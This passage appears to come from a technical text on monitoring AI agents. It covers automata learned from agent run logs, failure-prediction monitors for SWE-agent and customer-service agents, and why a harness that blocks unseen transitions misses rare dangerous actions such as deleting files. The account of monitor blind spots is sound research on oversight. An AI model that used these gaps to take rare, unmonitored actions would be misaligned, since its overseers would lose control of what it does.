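4. Delete arrows that occurred only once, unless a state has no other way out.

The sequence "search, edit, search, execute" produces a loop between "search" and "edit" and an arrow from "search" to "execute". The automaton's state records only the latest activity. Across 12 datasets, the automaton had between 7 and 43 states. On the eight sets of real runs with known outcomes, it could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in unseen records and rejected at least 99.9% of records whose steps the researchers had shuffled.

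Failing runs mostly follow the same transitions as successful ones, so how well a run fits the automaton hardly helps predict whether it will succeed. Cho and colleagues got better predictions by training a classifier on details such as how often a run visits each state and how unusual its transitions are. In their best result, on customer-service tasks for a telecom company, a failing run had a 94% chance of getting a higher risk score than a successful one, whereas guessing would give 50%.

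Predicting failure during a run is harder. A simple monitor for SWE-agent, which fixes bugs in software projects, raised its alarm an average of 32% of the way through a run. It caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been correct almost as often and would have caught every failure. Its F1 score would be 0.914, compared with the monitor's 0.904. On the ranking measure, features from about the same point in a run reach 66%. This monitor looks for patterns associated with failure, whereas the robot monitors described earlier test a stated requirement.

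Cho and colleagues also found that one automaton, built from the records of four language models, could follow every model's runs. They conclude that the harness shapes an agent's behavior more than the language model does. The single automaton is weak evidence for this, since it was built from all four models' records. Automata built separately for each model are stronger evidence, because they shared most of their transitions.

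These automata look like the machine in MarkovSim, where the harness refuses any transition that has no arrow. In an automaton built from records, however, a missing arrow means only that the transition was absent or too rare to keep, and the agent may still make it in a later run. A proof that this automaton never goes from "search" to "delete" therefore describes only past runs.

The method is especially likely to miss rare behavior. Cho and colleagues calculate that 693 records are enough to observe all 51 of SWE-agent's transitions with 95% probability, if each occurs in at least 1% of runs. A dangerous transition that occurs in one run in 1,000 has a 50% chance of appearing in none of those records and a 35% chance of appearing in exactly one, in which case the method would usually delete it.

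A developer could turn the description into a constraint by having the harness block every transition that the automaton lacks. This would also block legitimate but rare actions, such as recovering from an unusual error. It would control only the order of activities, since the single activity "execute" could cover both listing files and deleting them.
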